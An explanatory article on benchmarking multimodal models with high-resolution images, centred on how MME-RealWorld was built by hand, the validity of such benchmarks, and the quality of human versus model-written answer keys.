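# Testing multimodal models on high-resolution real-world images: difficulty, manual annotation and benchmark validity

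## Large images, multimodal models and benchmark validity

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. A user can send it a photograph of a street, a financial chart or a satellite view and ask about it. Researchers measure how well a model answers such questions using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers and a rule for scoring the replies. The result is usually a single percentage.

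Many practical questions depend on a very small part of a large image. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the examples of a vehicle a few pixels wide in a satellite scene and a license plate in one corner of a security camera frame. Around 2024, several groups began to build benchmarks from such images. For one of these, *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote 29,429 questions by hand. The meaning of a high score on such a test depends partly on how models process images and partly on how people built the test.

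### From pixels to tokens

*A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design as three modules in a row. A vision encoder compresses the picture into numerical features, one set for each small region. A projector converts those features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted picture and the question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece. The language model has no other access to the picture, so it can't recover details the encoder loses unless the system processes the original again in more detail.

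The small regions are patches, typically squares of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels (Schild and de Melo 2026, *Can't Find Waldo*). Patches become tokens, the units of a language model's input. Vendors publish their own counting rules. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use one token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture w pixels wide and h pixels high uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels uses 36 × 36, or 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels for its newer models.

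Each token takes up memory and computing time, and the number of tokens grows with the area of the image, so doubling both sides quadruples it. *ERASE* (2026), which proposes a way to prune visual tokens, puts a 2K image at about 3,000 tokens and a 4K image at about 16,000. Early models limited the number of tokens by resizing every image to one fixed size. The original LLaVA, an open model from 2023, resized every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and turned it into 256 tokens.

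Later models cut the picture into tiles and run the encoder on each. *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning* (2025), a reproduction of a tiling model named Monkey, explains that tiles keep local detail that a single resize would destroy, while keeping the amount of computation manageable. But a tile shows nothing beyond its edge, so some designs, such as the open model InternVL3, add a shrunken copy of the whole picture. Other models, including Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, accept pictures at their native size and let the number of tokens vary. Neither approach is clearly better. In the experiments for *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), native-size input did about as well as tiling on several benchmarks, and sometimes better.

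Schild and de Melo identify three points on this route where a small detail can vanish. The most obvious is shrinking. Every service that Vohra and Xu tested resizes images to fit its own limit. In their example of an 8000 by 6000 pixel drone photo, Claude's limit shrinks a car from 20 pixels across to about 6. This is less than a quarter of the width of a 28-pixel patch, so a single token may have to represent both the car and the asphalt around it. The limits also differ between generations of a model. According to Anthropic's table, newer Claude models receive a 2000 by 1500 pixel photograph, the average size in MME-RealWorld, at full resolution, while older ones receive it at 1269 by 952. The same question can therefore come with a blurrier image for one model than for another.

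The patch grid can also cut an object in two. Moving the grid by a few pixels changes which features end up in which token, even though the scene is the same. A long sequence of tokens may spread the language model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of its input) so thinly that the few relevant tokens have little influence.

To separate these effects, Schild and de Melo took 1,000 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and placed the images on larger white canvases, which adds tokens without changing the original pixels. Extending the canvas in both dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 10%, and hardly at all for models that accept images at their native size. Extending it in only one dimension, which adds fewer tokens but makes the image long and thin, lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%. If thinly spread attention were the main problem, the larger canvas should have lowered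 accuracy more. Shrinking is the cause with the strongest evidence, and an unusual image shape seems to be a separate problem.

### Items, keys and accuracy

An item is one benchmark question with its image, answer options and correct answer. The correct answers together form the answer key. In the format that MME-RealWorld uses, the model replies with one of five letters and a short program compares that letter with the key. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two match:

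accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = kᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, aᵢ is the model's answer to item i, kᵢ is the answer in the key, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula measures only agreement with the key. A model can match the key by perceiving the image, by already knowing the answer, or by guessing, which succeeds one time in five when there are five options.

Wrong answers can also come from failures of perception, reasoning or knowledge. Perception here means getting the visible facts right, such as reading a sign, counting the cars in a lot or naming the color of a roof. Reasoning means inferring something from those facts, such as where a car is likely to turn. Some questions also require outside knowledge, such as what a particular road sign means. The boundaries between these categories are unclear in practice. For their surveillance images, Zhang and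 colleagues classify counting objects as perception and adding up the counts of different objects as reasoning.

A benchmark's label does not show which ability limited a model's score. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems, points out that final-answer accuracy does not separate perceiving the picture correctly from reasoning about it faithfully. Two models can give the same wrong answer, one because it misread the picture and the other because it drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reading. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes estimating, for each pair of model and benchmark, how many of the model's errors stronger perception would fix and how many stronger reasoning would fix. *MMErroR* (2026) sorts errors more finely, with separate classes for misused knowledge and misunderstood questions.

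A perception benchmark should make everything easy except seeing the relevant detail. If a child could answer a question once someone pointed at the right spot, a wrong answer probably means that the model did not make out the spot. The model may also have misread the question or replied in a form that the scoring program could not parse.

### Validity as an argument

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In tests on high-resolution images, the phenomenon is perceiving real images, the task is answering questions about large photographs, the metric is accuracy, and the claim is that a given model perceives real images well. Twenty-nine expert reviewers applied this scheme to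 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow a stricter concept of validity from educational and psychological testing. On their account, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the benchmark itself. A measurement M implies an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A, written M ∧ A → I. They argue that anyone drawing the inference should state it exactly, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can make the whole inference fail even if the rest hold.

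ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, shows why the exact wording of the claim matters. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set, following the original collection procedure. Models scored about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed largely the same. ImageNet results were therefore much stronger evidence of which models classified images better than of any model's error rate on images in general.

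A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often produced rankings as similar as those from benchmarks for the same capability. Strong models may be strong at everything, or tests with different names may measure much the same thing, and it is impossible to tell which from the rankings alone.

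For benchmarks of large real-world images, five spans of the bridge need checking.

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong, so a model can lose a point for perceiving correctly. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 multimodal benchmarks. All 12 failed on 695 items, and human reviewers traced 27.8% of those to defects in the item. Perception questions may be especially prone to wrong keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found 134 items, out of 1,500 in the MMStar benchmark, on which all readable answers from three models agreed with each other but not with the key. Such items made up 14.4% of the fine-grained perception questions, compared with 4.4 to 6.8% in mathematics and reasoning. The paper treats them only as candidates for human review, because models often make the same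 mistakes. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time.

Benchmark items may be too easy to separate models. In the pool that Yuan and colleagues examined, 49.7% of the items had an average accuracy above 90%. A high score on easy items can still show that a model reads ordinary signs, but it is weak evidence of which of two good models reads them better.

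Models can answer some benchmark questions without seeing the image. Five models given only the text of the questions averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports text-only shortcuts even in benchmarks that center on vision.

Benchmark items may also have leaked into a model's training data, and *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes that leaked pictures and leaked text can each raise a score. Finally, the images may differ from those that people send, so scores may not carry over to them. The rebuilt ImageNet suggests that this can happen even when a benchmark has a perfect answer key and no leaks.

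Shortcuts and leaks raise scores, while wrong answer keys mostly lower them, so a benchmark with these faults can still produce plausible scores. When Yuan and colleagues removed the items they judged faulty, saturated or answerable without the image, the average score fell by 20.3%, but the ranking of 27 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Some of that drop was inevitable because the filter deliberately removes easy items. Still, as with ImageNet, the models' ranking was more stable than their scores.

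### Multimodal benchmarks in 2024

The push for harder tests arose in 2024, when the best models scored 80 to 90% on several popular multimodal benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues complained that the margins between advanced models had become too narrow to show which was better. Many benchmarks had fewer than 10,000 items, which made scores unstable; MM-Vet had 218. Some larger ones, such as SEED-Bench and MMT-Bench, used models to write their annotations, and Zhang and colleagues objected that the models' mistakes would carry over into the answer key. On Zhang and colleagues' own questions, none of the 29 models they tested reached 60%.

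Most of the older benchmarks also used small images. Of the 17 in the comparison, 15 had an average image size below one megapixel (one million pixels). An ordinary photo of 4000 by 3000 pixels has 12 megapixels.

| Benchmark | Items | Average image (pixels) | Megapixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 3,217 | 512 × 270 | 0.14 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 512 × 375 | 0.19 |
| TextVQA | 5,734 | 985 × 768 | 0.76 |
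| MME | 2,374 | 1161 × 840 | 0.98 |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 1536 × 863 | 1.33 |
| VizWiz | 8,000 | 1224 × 1224 | 1.50 |

Zhang and colleagues say MME had the highest resolution of the earlier benchmarks, but by their own figures RealWorldQA and VizWiz had larger images. This error hardly weakens their case, because even at these sizes a fixed-size encoder discards much less detail than it would from larger images, and a model could score well on most of these benchmarks without having to find something tiny in a crowded scene.

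A few groups had already built benchmarks with larger images. Li and colleagues, who surveyed 200 benchmarks that August, list V\*Bench, MagnifierBench and HR-Bench as tests of fine detail at high resolution. V\*Bench, however, has only 191 questions. Zhang and colleagues wanted to combine large images with many questions, and to have people write every question and answer.

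## How MME-RealWorld was built by hand

Zhang and colleagues began with more than 300,000 images from public datasets and the internet, and kept 13,366. Then 25 annotators and 7 experts on multimodal models wrote and checked 29,429 items covering five domains and 43 subtasks.

The team also chose the images by hand. Each image had to contain a small object worth asking about, have no glare or noise, and show a scene clear enough for a question to have only one answer. Their example is a question about a person in a blue shirt in the upper right corner, which works only if exactly one such person is there. Because the team chose images partly for their expected difficulty, a random sample from the same sources would probably have made an easier test.

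| Domain | Images considered | Images kept | English items | Chinese items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the wild | 150,259 | 3,293 | 6,240 | 2,115 |
| Remote sensing | over 70,000 | 1,298 | 3,738 | 300 |
| Diagrams and tables | not given | 2,570 | 5,933 | 1,204 |
| Driving | over 40,000 | 2,715 | 4,994 | 1,500 |
| Monitoring | over 10,000 | 1,601 | 2,694 | 798 |
| Total | over 300,000 | 11,477 | 23,599 | 5,917 |

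The team kept about 2% of the text and remote sensing images, but up to 16% of the monitoring images. The 11,477 images in the table belong to the English version, and the Chinese version adds 1,889.

The two versions together have 29,516 items, 87 more than the 29,429 that Zhang and colleagues give on their project page. Their dataset page has one question file per language but no breakdown that would explain the difference. The main text of the paper also gives 5,740 items for the five subtasks on reading text in photographs, while the counts in its appendix add up to 5,770. These differences are too small to change a model's score noticeably, but 29,429 is best read as an approximate total.

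The subtasks are narrower groups of questions, such as those on reading license plates or counting pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues write that each subtask has at least 100 questions, but some have fewer. Their chart of the benchmark divides reasoning about diagrams and tables into six subtasks with only 500 questions in total. A monitoring subtask on predicting where a vehicle or person will go next has 98.

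### Images and questions in the five domains

The largest domain, text in the wild, covers reading words and numbers in pictures of streets, shops, posters, comics and maps. Most of the images come from datasets that other researchers built for image restoration (sharpening or cleaning up poor pictures), such as HQ-50K, which has 50,000 high-quality images. These sources suit a test of fine detail because their images contain it, though they are probably cleaner than many phone photos. The biggest groups of questions concern products and advertisements (1,588 items) and books, maps and posters (1,555). Another 500 items need some reasoning, such as working out the result of a game from the scoreboard.

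For remote sensing, the team used aerial and satellite images. In one source, FAIR1M, each pixel covers 0.3 to 0.8 meters of ground, so a car is about 6 to 15 pixels long. The questions divide almost evenly between counting objects, naming their colors and describing their positions.

Zhang and colleagues rejected existing chart datasets such as ChartQA because the images were small and people could read them quickly. They searched the internet for denser material, such as financial reports with large charts. Of the 5,933 items on diagrams and tables, 4,018 require the model to find a value in a table. When the digits are sharp, the hard part is finding the right row and column.

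The download files for these domains differ greatly in size. The remote sensing images take up about 61 GB compressed, or 47 MB per image, while the diagrams and tables take up 0.24 GB, or less than 0.1 MB per image. File size is only a rough guide to how different the images are, because charts compress well, but the benchmark's average of 2000 by 1500 pixels is clearly taken over very different kinds of pictures.

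The driving images come from forward-facing cameras on a moving car. CODA, one of the four source datasets, contributes scenes with unusual objects, such as a garbage bag or a concrete block on the road. Another, DriveLM-nuScenes, already pairs its images with questions and answers about the car's surroundings and actions. The benchmark has 3,660 driving questions on perceiving the scene and 1,334 on reasoning about it, such as whether a white SUV is about to turn.

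According to the appendix, a researcher wrote the driving questions and answers from the labels in these source datasets. The answers therefore rely less on a fresh human reading of each picture than the phrase "manual annotation" suggests, and they may include facts that the picture doesn't show. In one printed example, the model has to predict what the car with the camera will do, and the options include driving slowly, at normal speed, fast and very fast. It is hard to see how anyone could tell a car's speed from one photograph, so the answer probably comes from the source datasets' records of the car's motion.

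For monitoring, the team used pictures from drones and fixed surveillance cameras, along with some infrared images. Of the 2,694 items, 1,600 are counting questions and another 300 ask for the sum of two or more kinds of object. Here too, the source datasets seem to have shaped the questions. Some items ask about "motors" and "awning-tricycles", which are categories in VisDrone, a dataset of drone images. *MME Unify*, a test set that reuses questions from MME-RealWorld, includes one in Chinese about the color of a person's coat, with a note that anyone standing or walking counts as a pedestrian and anyone else as a person. The note is probably there because VisDrone has separate categories for pedestrians and people. A model could therefore identify the coat's color correctly but still give a wrong answer because it misapplied the definition.

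The terms of use are unclear. Zhang and colleagues allow only academic research and forbid commercial use in their code's README, but their dataset page lists the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. They also promise to remove any image that infringes copyright, so the test items could change over time.

### Who wrote and who checked

Zhang and colleagues describe the staffing for each domain differently in the main text and the appendix.

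| Domain | Main text: writers | Main text: checkers | Appendix: writers | Appendix: checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the wild | volunteers | other volunteers | 20 volunteers | 3 experts |
| Remote sensing | 1 researcher | 1 researcher | 20 volunteers | 1 expert |
| Diagrams and tables | 2 volunteers | 1 volunteer | 20 volunteers, and 1 expert for reasoning | 3 experts |
| Driving | 1 volunteer | 1 volunteer | 1 researcher | 1 expert |
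| Monitoring | 2 volunteers | 1 volunteer | 2 researchers | 1 expert |

The paper calls the 25 annotators professionals and the project page calls them crowdsource workers, but both refer to all 32 people as volunteers. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, or the team may use "volunteer" loosely.

The difference matters because a rule elsewhere in the paper requires at least two professional researchers to cross-check every item. For remote sensing, driving and monitoring, both accounts mention only one checker. The rule could still hold for driving if the researcher who wrote the items counts as one of the two. But it conflicts with the appendix's account of remote sensing, in which volunteers wrote the items and one expert reviewed them. Readers can safely assume that a second person looked at each item, but not that two researchers did.

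Zhang and colleagues also argue that involving 32 people minimizes individual bias. That is plausible for the text domain, where 20 people wrote questions. But if the appendix is right, a single researcher wrote all 4,994 driving items, and that person's habits (such as how to count a half-hidden car or when to call a vehicle parked) could affect a fifth of the English version. A single reviewer might catch occasional mistakes but is less likely to notice a consistent habit.

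### Rules for writing an item

Each item has five options. The annotators wrote the correct answer and three distractors (wrong options meant to look plausible). Option E, the abstention option, usually states that the image does not show what the question asks about. E is correct in at most 5% of the items, and in all the others a person must be able to find the answer in the image. An annotator can write an item with E as the answer by asking about something that isn't there, such as the number of awning-tricycles on a street without any.

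The distractors either repeat text from elsewhere in the image or closely resemble the right answer. One question asks what an old man says in the fourth row of a comic page, and the distractors look like lines from other speech balloons. A model that can read every balloon will still fail if it looks at the wrong one. Another question asks about a hotel sign, and two of the options differ only in whether the first word is TIRANA or TIRANO. The model may find the sign easily but choose the wrong option because it misreads one letter.

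A third example, which asks for the phone number of a place named HOP INN, shows how the rules work together. It belongs to the contact information subtask, which has 577 items from 469 images. The annotator needed a photograph in which a legible phone number takes up only a small part of the image. The question names the inn but doesn't hint at where to look, so the model has to find the number before it can read it.

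Option D is 02380 557723. Options A (02380 667723) and B (02880 557722) each differ from it in two digits, and option C (02025 557753) differs in four. A model that can make out only the first five digits can't tell D from A. Option E is that the number is not in the image. During the test, the model receives the whole photograph, without the enlarged view in a red box that the paper includes for readers.

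Even without the photograph, a reader can work out that D is almost certainly the right answer. The other three numbers differ from D in two to four digits, but from one another in four to six. This is a risk whenever an annotator makes distractors by altering the correct answer, because the correct answer is then the one that all the others resemble.

The checks didn't catch everything. In one driving example, about which cars are moving and which are parked, options B and C are identical. If the repeated option is correct, a model can choose it and still be marked wrong for giving the other letter. This may only be a typing error in the figure, though Zhang and colleagues presumably picked their examples with some care.

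### The size limit in pixels

Another rule limits the object in question to a tenth of the image area, so that people can't spot the answer at first glance. It is looser than it sounds. An image of 2000 by 1500 pixels has 3,000,000 pixels, and a tenth of that is 300,000. A square with this area has sides of

√300,000 ≈ 548 pixels,

which is more than a third of the height of the image. Nobody has to search for an object of that size. In the benchmark's largest image, which measures 5304 by 7952 pixels, a tenth of the area is 4.2 million pixels, more than an entire average image.

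Even a model that shrinks its input should be able to handle an object at the size limit, because shrinking doesn't change the object's share of the image. Such an object would still take up about 25 of the 256 tokens that the original LLaVA uses per image.

For the driving images, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter size limit, focusing on objects that fill less than a hundredth of the image. In a 2000 by 1500 image, that is a square of about 173 pixels a side, which LLaVA would represent with two or three tokens. They explain that they chose small or distant objects because modern perception models have largely solved the traditional detection tasks in driving. When they later tried using a model to filter new images, they asked it to look for objects under a twentieth of the image area, or about 387 pixels a side.

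The size rule is also hard to apply to some questions. One monitoring question requires counting the cars and motorcycles in a scene with 133 of them. Each vehicle may be tiny, but together they could easily cover more than a tenth of the picture. Questions about the meaning of a whole scene have no single object to measure.

The limit therefore excludes only the most obvious targets, so meeting it is weak evidence that an item tests fine detail. Many items are much harder than the limit requires because the annotators chose to ask about small things.

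### The Chinese version

Earlier benchmarks made Chinese versions by running their English questions through a translation program. Zhang and colleagues avoided this because machine translation makes mistakes and because a Chinese question about a picture full of English text is an odd test of Chinese. If the answer is the wording of an English shop sign, the model mainly has to read English, even when the question is in Chinese.

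Their solution depends on whether the image contains text. For remote sensing, driving and monitoring, they selected items whose images have no English in them, and four researchers who know both languages translated the questions and answers. This gave 2,598 items. For the other two domains, they collected new images with Chinese text, including 300 tables and 301 diagrams, and annotators wrote 3,319 new items about them. (The paper puts the number of new images at 1,889, but the groups it lists add up to only 1,540.)

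The new items use the same approach to distractors, sometimes to an extreme. One asks for a company's cash holdings according to its balance sheet. The four figures offered as answers all begin with 175893714. Three differ only in the second decimal place, and the fourth has no decimals.

About 44% of the Chinese version is translated questions about images that the English version also uses. The benchmark's total includes these questions twice, and the number of distinct questions is a little under 27,000. The mix of domains also differs between the two versions. Remote sensing makes up 16% of the English items but 5% of the Chinese ones, so a model's overall scores in the two languages are not directly comparable.

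### Gaps in coverage and the cost of labor

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has few natural scenes. They did not use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, because its images are fairly small and many show only one object. They also had trouble finding complex, high-resolution pictures of nature with small objects. They plan to take such photographs or generate them with AI, although generated pictures would fit poorly in a benchmark of real-world images.

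MME-RealWorld has no domain for indoor scenes, health care, commerce, robotics or augmented reality, which its creators attribute to cost. Some of its surveillance images were taken inside malls and elevators, but their source dataset labels only people, so it offers little for questions about furniture or goods on a shelf. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a medical scan or find a tool on a cluttered workbench.

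Some of these omissions were deliberate. Zhang and colleagues wanted small, hard-to-see targets, and they considered the large, static objects in many robotics scenes too easy. They also avoided specialized tasks, such as predicting the path of a robot arm, in favor of basic abilities that multiple-choice questions can test.

Labor is the hardest limit to fix. People had to choose the images, write the questions and check the answers, and each new language or type of image would require much of that work again. Zhang and colleagues tried having models write the questions, but reviewing the results took about as long as writing questions by hand.

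## Human and model-made answer keys

Zhang and colleagues had people write the answers in MME-RealWorld because they didn't trust models to do it. In 2024 the best models answered only about half of the benchmark's questions correctly, so their answers would have made a poor key. The paper's introduction gives 50% for the best model, InternVL-2, but in its results Qwen2-VL ranks first, with 56.5% on the English version. Even if Qwen2-VL's answers had served as the key, 43.5% of the entries would have been wrong (assuming that the human key is right), and a model that perceived every image correctly would have scored only 56.5%.

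An answer key made by Qwen2-VL would have been more accurate for some types of question than others. On perception questions, the model got 81% right when it had to read text in photographs, but only 37% for surveillance images and 35% for driving scenes. After some correction, its key might have been usable for the text-reading questions, but hardly for the surveillance and driving ones.

The argument is incomplete, though, because writing a question differs from answering someone else's. A model that writes its own questions can ask about whatever it sees clearly, such as a large sign in the foreground, and record the right answer. Its answer key could then be mostly correct while the questions are too easy to be useful.

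### The trial with four models

In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate images for complexity and small objects, then write questions and answers. The ratings worked well and let annotators discard simple images quickly. The questions and answers were worse, because the questions were too easy or contained errors, especially when they required reasoning.

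Next, four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B) each wrote three questions with answers for the same image, following the benchmark's rules. Human experts kept the hardest and most reasonable ones. Some were good, but on the whole they were easier than human-written questions and had a significantly higher error rate.

The review saved little time, perhaps partly because an expert had twelve candidate questions per image and might have to find twelve small objects to check the answers, whereas someone who writes a question has already found the object. Offering fewer candidates, or marking the part of the image the model had used, might have saved more time.

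The paper doesn't report how many images the trial used or the error rates for the models or for people. The models are also old. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored models' descriptions of 1,038 crowded images under a rule that gives zero for missing any essential fact. GPT-4o scored 12.6% and the best model 70.1%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of 2024 wrote poor questions about large images without help, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

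### Keys based on crops, labels and metadata

The trial also tested only one way of using a model, giving it a whole image and asking it to invent questions. If a model has better information when it writes the answer key than when it takes the test, it can write a sound key for a question it would otherwise fail. With a crop of the right spot, for example, it doesn't have to find a tiny object in a large scene. Human annotators have the same advantage because they can enlarge the image as much as they like.

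Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind in *Grasp Any Region* for GAR-Bench, a benchmark about marked regions of images. The average region covers 4.4% of its image. For questions about basic properties, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro worked from the outline of one object at a time and listed its color, shape, material and texture, which is a much narrower task than inventing a question about an entire street.

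Metadata, such as a photograph's location and date, can settle questions that the image alone cannot. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled ImageNet's validation images. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to non-experts. The team confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

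Sensor records can serve the same purpose. For Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMTA*, a benchmark from a different group that combines images and video with measurements over time, one task was to say why a car braked. The team derived the answers by fixed rules from the car's recorded signals, including the brake pedal and turn signals, which the tested models don't receive. In a human check of 100 of these labels, 96% were correct. The same check covered 100 descriptions of places that a language model had written from metadata such as coordinates, vegetation and climate, and 93% of those were correct. (The descriptions are background for the questions, not answers.)

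The quality of an answer key may therefore depend more on what its author can see or look up than on whether that author is a person. MME-RealWorld's own driving questions relied on existing labels in this way.

But a key based on existing labels also inherits their errors. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels were wrong, and that problems with the dataset carried over into later test sets derived from it. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces many errors in its model-written material to the source data, which included cropped content and very small fonts. It also reports that the model sometimes corrected mistakes in the original annotations. In MME-RealWorld, a wrong label in a driving dataset could pass into the answer key, and a reviewer who consulted the same label would not notice.

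### Dividing the work between models and people

GAR-Bench and PerceptionRubrics both combine the work of models and human experts, but the experts had very different jobs in each. In GAR-Bench, eight experts chose the objects and wrote the answers to the reasoning questions, such as whether a marked shape is a real object or a reflection in a mirror. Gemini-2.5-Pro only drafted the lists of basic properties. Experts then checked every list, removed ambiguous or wrong entries and turned the rest into multiple-choice questions.

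Models did most of the writing for PerceptionRubrics. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 each described an image, then ranked and rewrote one another's descriptions for up to two rounds. Wei and colleagues discarded the image if the models didn't all settle on the same description. Otherwise, people carried out what the paper calls a "lightweight verification". Gemini-3-Pro then turned the descriptions into 10,718 true-or-false checks, which people refined.

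The PerceptionRubrics method saves far more labor, but it discards images on which strong models disagree, which are probably among the most useful for a test. It can also keep a mistake that all three models make, and Degtiarev and colleagues found that models often share mistakes. The human check may not catch the remaining mistakes, because the average description is 770 words long and a reader can confirm every sentence without noticing that the description omits a small object.

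A model-written key may also favor models similar to the one that wrote it. The four highest scores on PerceptionRubrics belong to Gemini and Seed models, and two of the three models that wrote its key come from those families. The top scorers may simply be the best models, and OpenAI's models gained no such advantage even though GPT-5.2 was the third model used to write the key. Wei and colleagues compared their ranking with users' votes on models' replies in Vision Arena and found the same order for five models. None of the five was a Gemini or Seed model, so this comparison can't rule out a bias toward those families.

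Using a model to look for errors in a finished answer key has similar limits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares human and automatic checks on a benchmark of scanned documents. Seven annotators spent about two years on the review and found wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method estimated an error rate of 2.0 to 6.0% and found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The method used a model trained on the same labels, and that model had learned the consistent mistakes and treated them as correct.

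Models detect some things that people miss. In a case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o's answers differed from their labels. In about half the cases they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the rest they kept their original answer. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. The evidence fits this, but it comes from a selection of difficult images and depends on the annotators' second opinion of their own labels. It doesn't give an error rate for people or GPT-4o on ordinary images.

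### Errors that remain after checking

The most detailed of these audits comes from a benchmark that models mostly wrote. *SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) contains 192,904 multiple-choice questions about 9,668 images of fire and smoke. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-5.4 checked and corrected them in two rounds. Three smaller models then answered every question. People reviewed only the 7,137 questions (3.7%) for which the three models all gave different answers or their majority answer contradicted the key.

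When people later audited 2,800 questions, they found errors in 12.9%. The error rate ranged from 4% to 20% by scene type. About a quarter of the errors concerned whether fire or smoke was visible and what it looked like. In one case, the answer marked correct was a visible flame, but the image showed a pile of unlit wood. Another 17% were formatting errors, such as an answer with the right text but the wrong letter, which can make a model lose a point even if it perceives the image perfectly.

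The figures for the vote among the three smaller models don't fit together. By the paper's counts, all three matched the key on 52.4% of the questions and exactly two matched it on another 43.9%. On average, each model must therefore have matched the key on at least

0.524 + ⅔ × 0.439 ≈ 82%

of the questions. But the paper gives agreement rates of only 52 to 57% for the three models. Those rates may refer to an earlier version of the key. If they refer to the same version, people should have reviewed far more than 3.7% of the questions.

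SAFIRE's 12.9% error rate comes from a mostly automatic process with a little human review, so it is not an estimate for a benchmark like MME-RealWorld, where a second person was supposed to look at each item. But human annotators also leave errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Mingtian Zhang, 2026) changed 106 of the 1,082 entries in a human-annotated benchmark about long PDF documents. Of these, 26 had a plainly wrong answer, 16 had an incomplete one, and 14 were marked unanswerable although the document contained the answer. Most of the others had defective questions or questions with two defensible readings. In ten cases the benchmark came with the wrong document, so the paper removed the questions.

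Some of the mistakes could easily occur in tests on high-resolution images. One answer gave 17 entries for a table that has 15, because the annotator had counted wrapped lines as separate entries. Other annotators copied a number from the neighboring row. Mingtian Zhang calls this the hardest kind of mistake to spot because the wrong number looks plausible. MME-RealWorld has many questions about dense tables, so its answer key could contain similar mistakes.

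The 106 changes don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. Mingtian Zhang looked at questions that one system had answered confidently without getting credit, which is an efficient way to find wrong keys but doesn't produce a random sample. The review also left unchanged about 95 counting and listing questions on which a capable system disagreed with the key, because there was no proof that the key was wrong.

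| Annotations | How they originated | How people checked them | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation labels | crowd workers | trained annotators relabeled the images with help from models | about 12% |
| RVL-CDIP test labels | non-specialists tagged documents | seven annotators reviewed the pages | 11.8%, including uncertain labels |
| SAFIRE questions | models, with human review of 3.7% | people audited 2,800 questions | 12.9% |
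| MMTA braking labels | rules applied to recorded signals | two annotators checked 100 labels | 4% |
| MMTA place descriptions | a language model, from metadata | two annotators checked 100 descriptions | 7% |

The three figures near 12% are probably a coincidence, since they come from different tasks that define errors differently. For the same reason, the table can't show whether people or models write better keys. Comparing them would take a study in which both write keys for the same large images and independent experts check the results.

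### The effect of wrong keys on scores

The effect of wrong keys on a score depends on how many there are and how often a model happens to match them. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers match. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em.

Take SAFIRE's error rate, e = 12.9%, and a model that perceives every image correctly. Its accuracy on the sound items is 100%, and it never matches a wrong key, so m = 0. Its score is

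(1 − 0.129) × 1 + 0.129 × 0 = 0.871,

or 87.1%. No model can score higher on such a benchmark unless it gives some of the same wrong answers as the key. It might do so by chance, because it makes the same mistakes as the key's author, or because it saw the key during training.

Wrong keys lower a model's measured accuracy by e(a − m), where e is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's true accuracy and m is how often it matches a wrong key. A strong model therefore usually loses more than a weak one. With e at 12.9% and m = 0, a model with a true accuracy of 50% loses about 6.5 points, while a perfect model loses 12.9. Mingtian Zhang makes this point about long documents, where a weak system fails the faulty questions anyway but a strong one loses credit for correct answers. The resulting limit on scores looks like a limit of the models. Keeping only items that models fail makes the problem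 worse, because it concentrates wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, for the five most accurate models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images, 42 to 48% of the errors fell on images with suspect labels.

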